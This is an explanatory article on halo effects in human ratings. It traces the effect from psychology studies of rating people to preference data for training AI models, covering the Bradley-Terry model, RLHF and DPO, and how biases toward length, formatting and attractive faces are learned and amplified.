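# Halo effects in human raters of AI outputs and how to correct for them

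## What a halo effect is and how ratings train a model

The halo effect is the tendency for one impression of something to colour judgements of its other qualities. Psychologists first described it in ratings of people. For example, a supervisor who likes an employee tends to rate them as cleverer and more dependable than the evidence warrants. The effect can also influence language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on human ratings. A rater, or annotator, compares answers to the same request, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. If a confident tone raises the rater's opinion of an answer's accuracy, the model learns to sound confident. A cue is an observable feature of an answer that can sway a rater, such as length, bold text or assertive wording.

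### Two studies of people rating people

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in a paper titled *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He studied ratings in which army officers scored their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and calculated how strongly the scores for different qualities correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one. In one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, according to the handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. For three other raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership.

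Thorndike complained that such correlations were "too high and too even". The evenness is the stronger evidence of a halo effect. Intelligence plausibly helps a person to lead but has much less to do with build, so an officer who judged each quality separately should produce a strong correlation between intelligence and leadership and a weak one between intelligence and build. Instead the two were almost the same, as they would be if a general opinion of each cadet had influenced every score.

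Correlated ratings don't prove that raters are biased, though. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average, in which case even a perfect rater's scores would correlate. Researchers call this real part of the correlation true halo, and the part that comes from the rater illusory halo. To isolate illusory halo, Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment that changed the overall impression and held the particular qualities fixed.

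The researchers filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a pronounced accent in English. In the warm version, he welcomed class discussion and spoke well of his students. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Of 118 University of Michigan students, half watched the warm version and half watched the cold one. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent, each on an eight-point scale.

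Liking averaged 5.48 in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group, so the two performances had the intended effect. Most students in the warm group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most in the cold group found them irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, but a large majority of the cold group did not.

Effect size d allows shifts like these to be compared across studies. It is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Nisbett and Wilson reported t-values, which convert to d by the formula d = 2t/√N for two equal groups totaling N people. After conversion, the groups differed by about 1.6 in liking, 0.87 in ratings of appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.70 for accent. Roughly half of the shift in liking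 carried over into each of the three qualities.

The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions. A group that small could miss a modest difference, and the students could not hear whether he softened his accent, so the result for appearance is firmer than those for mannerisms and accent.

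The students' beliefs about their own ratings matter at least as much to anyone who manages raters. The experimenters asked 34 of the original participants whether their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his qualities, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his qualities had affected their liking for him. The cold group said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, the opposite of the influence the experiment had created. (They could have been partly right if all three were unattractive to begin with, but then the warm group was wrong to report no such effect.) Most held to their denials under further questioning. One student insisted, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it." A rater's sincere report of having ignored an answer's formatting is therefore very little evidence about whether the formatting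 mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at qualities they know little about. In the strong form, the impression alters their judgement of something they can fully see, such as the instructor's face. Both can occur when people rate AI answers. A rater who cannot check a medical claim may rely on how authoritative it sounds, and a rater who can see every sentence may still find the reasoning clearer because the layout is pleasant.

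### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt (the request given to the model) and two or more answers to it. The rater can score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare them. Comparison is more common, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An early interface at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, so it had no midpoint for a tie.

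Most of that detail disappears before training. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a 2026 talk that accompanies the textbook, nearly all developers reduce the comparison to a preference pair, which consists of one chosen and one rejected answer. In one of the lecture's examples, the first answer is just "Paris." and the second, which the rater prefers, adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Nobody can tell from the stored record whether the rater chose it for the date, the landmark or the extra length, or thought the two answers were nearly equal. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since the rater only had to prefer it to the alternative.

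A halo can enter the data even when the rater answers a single question. That answer combines the rater's impressions of accuracy, helpfulness, tone and format, so a cue that raises several of them is counted several times.

To learn from such votes, developers need a rule that connects them to a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that assigns each answer a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

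$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that the probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. The odds that A wins are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, which here equals $e^{r_A-r_B}$. The gap itself, $r_A-r_B$, is the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds.

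Raising e to the log-odds gives the number of wins per loss, and dividing that number by itself plus one gives the win rate. For log-odds of 0.85, that is 2.34 wins per loss and a win rate of 2.34/3.34, or 0.70.

| Log-odds | Wins per loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 0.85 | 2.34 | 70% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |

Log-odds are useful because, in this model, separate influences add up. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 log-odds, but raters lean towards length by 0.85. The short answer ends up 0.35 behind and wins only 41% of votes, although it would have won 62% without the lean. Percentages do not add this way. The same lean moves an even contest by 20 points, but one that the longer answer was already winning 90% of the time by less than 6.

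There are two common routes from preference pairs to a trained model. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally they train the language model to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make this quantity, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

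$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the quantity is small when the model gives the chosen answer a high probability of winning.

That procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a vote from bad ones. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a reward model that correctly scores the answers equally has an average loss of 0.69. A model that scores the longer answer 0.85 higher has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for those votes. Because training only minimizes this loss, it favors the biased model.

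The second route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward in the older method can be rewritten in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The score of an answer becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. In this expression π is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training holds the two together. DPO puts these scores into the same loss as before, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The method is still in wide use: *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a paper from November that modifies it, describes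 it as the foundation of modern preference alignment.

A modest bias among raters can become a large one in the model. If DPO fitted the 70% preference for length exactly, the score gap would be 0.85. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the two log probability ratios would then differ by 8.5, and the model's odds of writing the longer answer instead of the shorter would grow by a factor of about 4,900. The older method has the same theoretical optimum, since Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from it. With limited data and a limited number of steps, real training usually stops well short of this, but it may still turn a tolerable bias in the votes into an unacceptable one in the product.

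### Why more raters do not help

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more of them. This works against random error, meaning mistakes that fall in no particular direction. If a fifth of raters click at random, an answer that should get 70% of the votes gets about 66%. It still leads, and a larger sample makes its lead easier to detect.

Collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If every rater leans towards the longer of the two equally good answers by 0.85, that answer is expected to get 70% of the votes, however many people vote. The correct result is 50%. With 100 votes, the 95% margin of error runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000, it runs from 69% to 71%.

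Majority voting amplifies a bias that raters share. A single rater picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but a majority of three picks it 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. Storing only the majority verdict of eleven raters therefore increases the bias from 0.85 to about 2.5 in log-odds. High agreement between raters doesn't reveal this bias, because sharing it makes them agree more often. Two such raters agree on 58% of these pairs, compared with 50% if neither were biased.

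Raters can also be unstable without being random, which is a separate problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores people gave when they rated nearly the same item twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

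In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters changed the average ratings, which would have stayed roughly the same if the inconsistency were pure noise. The removal reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this difference as the shift that filtering produces, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two groups.

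Consistent raters are not necessarily accurate. Someone who scores almost every request 100 will have a high average and hardly any inconsistency, so part of the gap could come from how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

Retests are even more limited for detecting halo effects. A retest can expose a cue that changes between the two occasions. One PluriHarms rater, for example, scored two requests for the same dangerous reactor instructions at 100 and 0, apparently because the technical wording differed. But a rater who always favours the longer answer will make the same choice every time and pass. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, in which a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" appears perfectly reliable while measuring the wrong thing. Filtering for consistency might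 even strengthen a halo in the data by keeping the people who apply the same shortcut every time.

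## Deciding whether a cue is a bias or part of quality

Raters often prefer longer answers, but that alone doesn't establish a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the votes. The raters may have favored length itself, or the longer answers may have covered more of what the prompt asked for.

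Anyone who runs a rating project has to decide whether length is a bias or part of quality before correcting for it. If length itself swayed the raters, a model trained on the uncorrected votes learns to pad its answers. But penalizing length when the longer answers were better teaches the model to leave things out. Most real cases are probably a mixture, so the project has to decide how much of the length effect to remove.

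### True and illusory halo in job ratings

Psychologists who study job ratings faced this problem decades earlier. They tried to separate true halo, the real correlation between employees' qualities, from illusory halo, the part that raters add. Both can be large. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies. After they controlled for halo and three other sources of error, a single general factor still explained 60% of the variance in job performance. But halo had inflated the correlations between qualities by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.67 or 0.82.

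AI answers plausibly have a general factor too, since a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more accurate and clearer.

For most of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that halo made ratings worse. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the evidence and judged every major element of the standard view "either wrong or problematic". They called for a moratorium on using measures of halo as an outcome in applied research. In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) had already pointed out that the field had no agreed definition of halo.

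*Ubiquitous Halo*, a 1981 review by the psychologist W. H. Cooper, discussed several studies in which raters who showed more halo were slightly more accurate. According to Tallarigo's *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes* (1988), Cooper suggested that some raters use their beliefs about which qualities go together as a shortcut, which helps if those beliefs are roughly right. A field study of sales staff, *Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, also found that halo does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

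Part of the paradox comes from how researchers measured halo. Suppose two qualities really correlate at 0.60. A rater whose scores for them correlate at 0.65 is counted as having more halo than one whose scores correlate at 0.30, but is much closer to the true correlation. In laboratory ratings, Tallarigo found that two measures of accuracy rose with the observed correlation between scores, but fell as that correlation moved further from the true one in either direction.

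Halo can distort ratings even when the observed correlations between qualities are lower than the true ones. Several studies had found this pattern, called negative halo. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, reanalysed two of them and argued that imprecise scoring can hide a real halo, because imprecision weakens correlations while halo strengthens them. Imprecision might cut a true correlation of 0.60 to 0.35, and halo might then raise it to 0.50. The observed correlation would be below the true one even though halo had added 0.15.

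Halo doesn't necessarily make every rating less accurate, but the correlation between a rater's scores is a poor guide to how much halo there is or what harm it does. It is also a poor guide to true halo, the real correlation between the qualities being rated. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations in their ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found no relation between the amount of true halo and the influence of raters' general impressions.

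Subtracting the entire advantage of longer answers would remove some real differences in quality. A similar proposal in the job-rating literature was to subtract each rater's overall evaluation from their specific scores. Murphy (1982), in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, objected that this inevitably removes some real differences between employees along with the halo.

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt called it "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings". Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, dispute this. They applied a newer statistical model to essays from a German language exam. The model estimates whether each marker finds it harder to give high scores on some criteria than on others, as an ordinary marker does, or applies one general standard to all of them, as a marker with a halo does. In one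 of two datasets, it flagged three of 12 markers as possible cases. But it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without halo, so the evidence that those three had one is weak.

The method also depends on some markers being free of halo. If they all applied one general standard, the criteria would appear equally difficult, and the model would count the similar scores as true halo. Eckes and Jin describe a related limitation of having a different person score each quality. This stops one person's impression from spreading across the scores, but the same feature of an essay can still sway every marker.

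### Bias as extra weight on a cue

The lens model, a theory of judgement from the 1950s, gives a more exact way to state the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies it to AI answers. A reader can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues such as length and layout. The model separates the links between these cues and the real quality from the links between the cues and the reader's judgement.

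Researchers can estimate how much weight a rater gives each cue by collecting many judgements of answers whose cues vary. To find out how much weight the cue deserves, they also need a separate measure of quality. Bias is the difference between the two:

$$\text{bias} = \text{weight the rater gives the cue} - \text{weight the cue deserves}$$

Suppose answers with bullet points are slightly more accurate than others, enough to justify a lean towards them of 0.20 in log-odds. If raters judging accuracy lean towards bullet points by 0.85, their bias is the excess, 0.65. If they lean by only 0.10, they give the cue too little weight and their bias is −0.10.

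How much weight a cue deserves depends on what else the rater knows. A rater who can't check a medical answer may reasonably treat length as a clue to accuracy, if the longer answers in that batch are better researched. A doctor who has verified every statement learns nothing more about accuracy from the word count, so if she still rates longer answers as more accurate, that is a halo effect.

Even when it is sensible for raters to guess accuracy from a cue, the guess can still do harm once a model is trained on their ratings. Bullet points may predict accuracy among the answers that raters saw, but a model can learn to add them without getting more facts right. As it does so, bullet points stop predicting accuracy, and the weight that raters gave them is no longer justified.

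### Why votes alone cannot separate bias from quality

Ferrara and colleagues proved that collecting more votes will not solve this problem. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with a number θ for each rater, which measures how far that rater leans towards answers with a particular cue. The chance that rater k prefers answer A to answer B becomes

$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)\big)$$

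Here σ is the function from the original Bradley-Terry formula, and δ is 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The score r is the answer's real quality, including whatever the cue contributes to it.

In the easiest case, two answers are identical except that A has the cue. The rater's log-odds of choosing A are then a + θ, where a is the cue's real worth and θ is the rater's bias toward it. If A wins 70% of the votes, then a + θ = 0.85. The cue could be worth 0.85 with no bias ("all quality"), it could be worth nothing with a bias of 0.85 ("all bias"), or it could make answers worse by 0.30 with a bias of 1.15. All three accounts predict that A wins 70% of the votes.

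Knowing who cast each vote helps, but only partly. Suppose two raters cast equal numbers of votes on such pairs. Rater 1 picks the answer with the cue 60% of the time and rater 2 picks it 80% of the time, so it still wins 70% overall. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, which average 0.90. (This is slightly more than 0.85 because averaging log-odds is not the same as averaging percentages.)

| Account | Cue's real worth | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Predicted votes for the cue |
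|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average, all quality | 0.90 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 60% and 80% |
| Half and half | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.94 | 60% and 80% |
| All bias | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 60% and 80% |

In every row, rater 2's bias exceeds rater 1's by 0.98. The cue's real worth is the same for every rater, so it cancels when one rater's log-odds are subtracted from the other's. Two raters who never judged the same pair can still be compared through a chain of other raters, each of whom judged a pair in common with the next. To compare all raters in a project, these chains must link everyone, and every rater must have judged at least one pair in which only one answer had the cue. Ferrara and colleagues note that assigning raters at random achieves this in the datasets they use. They prove in Theorem 3 that, under these conditions, the votes determine every difference in bias between raters.

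The votes don't determine the average bias. If we add any number c to the cue's worth and subtract c from every rater's bias, the sum a + θ stays the same for each rater (their Corollary 4). Pairs that also differ in content don't help, because c still cancels when only one answer has the cue, and the cue doesn't affect the comparison when both or neither have it. The accounts in the table therefore predict the same votes on every pair in the dataset, however large it grows.

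A project therefore can't identify unbiased raters by looking for typical ones. If a manager dismisses rater 2 for leaning too far, rater 1 may still be overvaluing the cue by 0.41 or undervaluing it by 0.49, and nothing in the votes favours either possibility. If the project assumes the cue has no real worth, a statistical model will give a definite figure, but that figure depends on the assumption.

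The choice has a large effect on training. Counting the whole 0.85 as quality leads DPO to increase the model's odds of writing the version with the cue 4,900-fold, as calculated earlier, while counting it all as bias leaves those odds unchanged.

### Outside information that can settle the matter

Expert-checked labels are one way to separate bias from quality. Suppose specialists with no bias compare the same pairs and choose the version with the cue 55% of the time, which is 0.20 in log-odds. Quality then accounts for 0.20 of the ordinary raters' preference for the cue, and the remaining 0.65 is bias. Ferrara and colleagues point out that a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased would be enough, but leave this to future work.

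It is hard to know whether the experts are unbiased. Eckes and Jin warn that expert ratings cost extra and may themselves contain illusory halo. If the specialists in the example were biased towards the cue by 0.30, its real worth would be −0.10, and the project would underestimate its raters' bias by the same amount.

Tallarigo describes a procedure from research on job ratings in which researchers decided in advance how good each performance should be, then wrote scripts to match and filmed them. Experts studied and rated the tapes, and the researchers checked those ratings against the intended scores. A project that rates AI answers could similarly plant known errors in them. Looking up each factual claim in a reliable source is better than asking for an expert's impression.

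Another option is to edit an answer so that the cue changes but the content stays the same, much as Nisbett and Wilson changed an instructor's manner but not his face. If raters prefer the version with the cue, better content can't be the reason. The cue may still be valuable in itself, though, because votes on the edited pair measure only the sum a + θ.

Whether the edit can separate bias from quality therefore depends on the question the rater answered. If the rater judged accuracy and both versions make the same claims, a is zero and the whole lean is bias. But if the rater judged which answer is better overall, a remains unknown, because a numbered list may really be easier to follow than a dense paragraph.

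In that case, someone has to choose how much of the cue they want. The choice is fairly easy for some cues. Ferrara and colleagues give the example of a model that signs its answers with a first name, where women's and men's names might each appear half the time. They argue that length and formatting have no comparable fair value, so their training method, BA-DPO, aims to keep these at the starting model's rate. This target is convenient, but they acknowledge that the starting rate is an accident of the model's earlier training.

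A developer could instead write a rule for each kind of request, such as one sentence for a simple factual question and numbered steps for a repair. Nobody can prove such a rule correct from the ratings, but people can object to a written rule and check whether the model follows it, which is much harder with a preference implicit in thousands of votes. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people the decision affects.

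### Whether style is part of what readers want

There is a good argument that a cue often has value in itself. In *Style and information*, another chapter of the textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and that a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. The chapter's AI example is Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Its high scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between AI answers, are widely attributed to a more fun personality. Lambert argues that if training makes models more fun, it has delivered something of value. This explanation of Llama 3's scores is a common opinion rather than an experimental result, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

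For questions about overall preference, the argument is largely right. Lambert observes that developers use preferences where there is no correct answer, and gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A rater who picks the poem with the better rhythm hasn't made a mistake, because rhythm is part of what makes a poem good.

The weight people give to length also appears to partly reflect what they want. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in the PRISM dataset. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Removing the effect of length entirely would override these wishes. But the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that all of the weight on length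 is deliberate.

General surveys of values are unlikely to show how much weight people give to the length of an answer. Participants' rankings of broad priorities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be will probably learn more by asking about length directly.

Even for overall preference, a rater's taste may be the wrong standard. Lambert asks whether judgements made by people at work carry over to the people who will use the product. Someone paid to compare dozens of answers may welcome headings that make them easy to skim, while a user who asked for the time in Lisbon wants one line. Tastes can also change with use, since an answer that looked thorough may be tiresome to act on. The case for counting a style preference as quality is strong if the intended users share it and still hold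 it after using the answer.

Formatting, such as putting a date in bold, doesn't make an answer more accurate, even if readers enjoy the answer more. If two versions of an answer make the same claims with the same certainty, any difference in their accuracy ratings is illusory halo. The certainty must match because deleting "probably" from a sentence changes what it claims. Extra length can also affect accuracy when the added sentences contain new claims, true or false.

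A vote based only on tidiness adds no information about accuracy beyond what the developer could get more cheaply by using software to count headings. This is true even if tidy answers are usually more accurate, in which case favouring them may be a reasonable guess for a rater who can't check the facts.

The same lean of 0.85 towards bullet points may therefore be partly legitimate when raters vote on which answer is more useful, but entirely a bias when they vote on which is more accurate.

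## Attractive presentation and pleasant tone

Psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying how physical attractiveness affects the way people judge others, much longer than anyone has studied the formatting or tone of AI answers. Most AI answers have no face, so we can't assume the effect is the same size for them. But the research shows which judgements a pleasing appearance changes most, and whether it still matters when people have better information.

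### Attractive faces

In *What is beautiful is good* (1972), Dion, Berscheid and Walster asked university students to judge the personality and prospects of an attractive, an average and an unattractive person from photographs. The students expected the attractive people to have more desirable personalities, better jobs and happier marriages, but not to be better parents. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* (1990), Dion recalled wondering whether looks influence beliefs about a person's "less immediately observable characteristics". Raters of AI answers are in a similar position, since they can see an answer's layout at once but have to work to check its facts.

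Those students had only a photograph, so they mostly had to guess. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Landy and Sigall had male students mark an essay that came with a photograph of its supposed author, who was either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The attractive author received higher marks, as Hill (1974) reports in a thesis, and the difference was largest when the essay was poor. This is the attractiveness experiment closest to rating AI answers, because the markers could read the whole essay they were judging.

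The result may partly reflect attraction between the sexes, which has no equivalent in text formatting such as bulleted lists. Later experiments with essays found the effect again when men judged a woman's work, but not when women did, and a male author's looks made no difference. *Influence of Physical Attractiveness and Gender on Patient Preferences* (2024) found a similar pattern with online doctors. Participants rated very attractive doctors as more competent than moderately attractive ones only when the doctor's gender differed from their own (d of about 0.49, calculated from the reported averages). Other research, including the 1972 experiment, found that the effect did not depend on gender in this way.

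Attractiveness affects some judgements much more than others. In a meta-analysis, Eagly and colleagues (1991) found a moderate effect overall. It was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. *Under the knife* (2021), an experiment on attitudes to women who seek plastic surgery, also found a weaker effect on moral qualities. Its averages convert to a d of 0.57 for competence, 0.49 for warmth, and 0.22 for morality.

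Attractiveness affects judgements even when people have met the person they are judging. In *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) pooled studies in which people judged someone they had met or dealt with, such as teachers judging their own pupils. The difference between attractive and unattractive adults was 0.50 overall, equivalent to 62% of attractive adults and 38% of unattractive adults receiving an above-average judgement. For children the difference was 1.11.

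The adult effect was largest for competence at work, at 0.90 in the text and 0.96 in the results table, although this figure comes from only seven samples with 246 people in total. The effect was 0.49 for social appeal and lowest for psychological adjustment, at 0.25. Langlois and colleagues had expected looks to affect social judgements more than judgements of ability, and were surprised by the result. In a rating project, then, a cue with no bearing on competence may still affect competence ratings.

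Some of the difference may be true halo. Langlois and colleagues also found that attractive people behaved more positively and had more positive traits, so the people judging them were partly right. But an earlier review they cite found a correlation of only 0.04 between adults' looks and their intelligence, so looks should count for almost nothing when judging intelligence.

People also largely agree about who is attractive. Langlois and colleagues reported that the average ratings of adult panels had a reliability of 0.90, so a second, similar panel would produce nearly the same ranking. Hiring more raters will not average out a halo that comes from shared taste, because the raters share it.

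A halo that comes from personal taste is different because it partly cancels out across raters. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, had 547 people meet and rate one another. The group's shared view of someone's attractiveness did not significantly predict how positive an impression that person made, but a rater's own view did. The influence could run in either direction, since people may find someone better looking because they already like them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did with the warm instructor.

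### The same face with and without a filter

Attractive and unattractive people may also differ in other ways, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, avoided this problem by applying a beauty filter to photographs of 462 people. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten faces on seven-point scales. No participant saw both versions of the same face, and the researchers did not mention the filter.

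Average attractiveness rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and ratings of the other four qualities also rose. The fitted lines imply average gains of about 0.75 points for sociability and happiness, 0.5 for intelligence and 0.3 for trustworthiness. The gain in sociability was thus roughly half the gain in attractiveness, while the gain in trustworthiness was only about a fifth of it. This fits the earlier finding that looks affect ratings of social qualities most and moral qualities least.

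Since the person is the same in both photographs, a real difference in intelligence can't explain the result. But the filter also makes people look younger, and its reshaping of the eyes and lips could make a face look happier for reasons unrelated to a halo. Gulati and colleagues argue that age is not the main explanation, because attractiveness predicted the ratings far better than age did.

The effect also levelled off. Among the 79 faces that already scored at least 5 for attractiveness, the filter did not raise ratings of intelligence or trustworthiness by a statistically significant amount. By analogy, adding headings to a plain answer may affect its ratings more than adding more headings to a polished one. This is only a guess, but a project could easily test it.

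### Avatars and generated images

The method of these experiments, changing only the appearance, applies to AI outputs better than their numerical results do. The research on faces doesn't show how much a bold heading would change ratings, or whether it would affect judgements of accuracy more than judgements of helpfulness, so those questions need evidence from AI outputs.

Some AI systems have a face. *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (2025) tested virtual assistants for health questionnaires, all of which performed the same task in the same way. Participants still rated them differently, most of all on competence. Two avatars in medical roles scored highest, while a cartoon beaver and an avatar in goth style scored lowest.

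The study was small (its percentages imply about 44 participants), and it varied much more than just beauty. A medical uniform suggests expertise, so participants may have reasonably taken it as a sign of competence. But the uniform was no evidence of how well the software worked. A company that gave its medical chatbot a white coat could expect higher competence ratings even if the answers were no better.

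Generated images allow a more direct comparison with the research on faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (October 2026) found that people rank AI images higher when the faces in them are more attractive. The same bias appears in image reward models and in the output of image generators trained on human preferences. In the paper's simulated leaderboards, attractiveness could push synthetic images above real ones, so a developer could climb the ranking by making faces prettier without improving the images in other ways.

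As with formatting, a preference for attractive faces is a halo effect only if it changes a judgement about something else, such as whether the image matches its prompt. Someone who asks for a picture of an exhausted nurse at the end of a night shift does not want the nurse to look like a fashion model, even if raters like the picture.

There is only indirect evidence on whether people rate beautiful images as more faithful to the prompt. *RePrompt* (2023) tested a method that rewrites prompts so that images convey an emotion more clearly. Raters scored the resulting images higher for emotion. They also scored them higher for matching the scene and elements in the original text, which the researchers had not expected. A halo could explain this, since a more expressive picture may seem better in every respect. But the rewritten prompts may also have produced images that showed the scene more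 clearly. The experiment also did not vary beauty itself.

Two older projects tried to separate these judgements. For *Imagen 3* (2024), an image generator from Google, raters compared the visual appeal of two images without seeing the prompt, so a good match with the prompt could not raise an image's score for appeal. An image's appeal could still raise its score for matching the prompt, because raters must see both the image and the prompt to judge the match.

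For *ImageReward* (2023), raters scored how well an image matched the text separately from its fidelity, meaning whether objects have the right shape and features. A unicorn with two horns, for instance, should lose points for fidelity. But to get the top fidelity score, an image had to be "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors. Raters who followed this instruction had to count beauty as part of fidelity, so some of the correlation between the two would come from the rating form.

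*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (October 2026) found comparatively little bias towards attractive faces in *ImageReward*. It suggests this may be because *ImageReward*'s raters described each image and scored its quality before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. This explanation is plausible but untested.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

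Formatting is the closest equivalent to a pleasant appearance in written answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often certain features appeared in the answers human and AI judges preferred and in those they rejected. The human votes come from 49,865 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and the AI votes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, compared answers from 258 models with its own.

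| Feature | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

These percentages also give a minimum for how often an answer with a feature beat one without it. If bold text never appeared in both answers of a pair, an answer with bold text would have beaten one without it 7.6 times for every 4.5 losses, or 63% of the time. Any pairs in which both answers had bold text would add equally to both percentages, so excluding them would make the ratio more lopsided. The true win rate is therefore at least 63%, or 0.52 in log-odds. The same calculation gives at least 55% for lists.

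The evidence on emojis is weaker. The paper's abstract implies that people share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, but its discussion of the results says they do not. The counts slightly favor both, but the difference for emojis, about 360 preferred answers against 310 rejected ones, is too small to support a firm conclusion.

None of these figures separates formatting from quality. The answers people preferred were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160, and better models may use more bold text. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also rough, because they judged different answers. In AlpacaEval, one answer in every pair came from GPT-4, so its formatting affects the totals.

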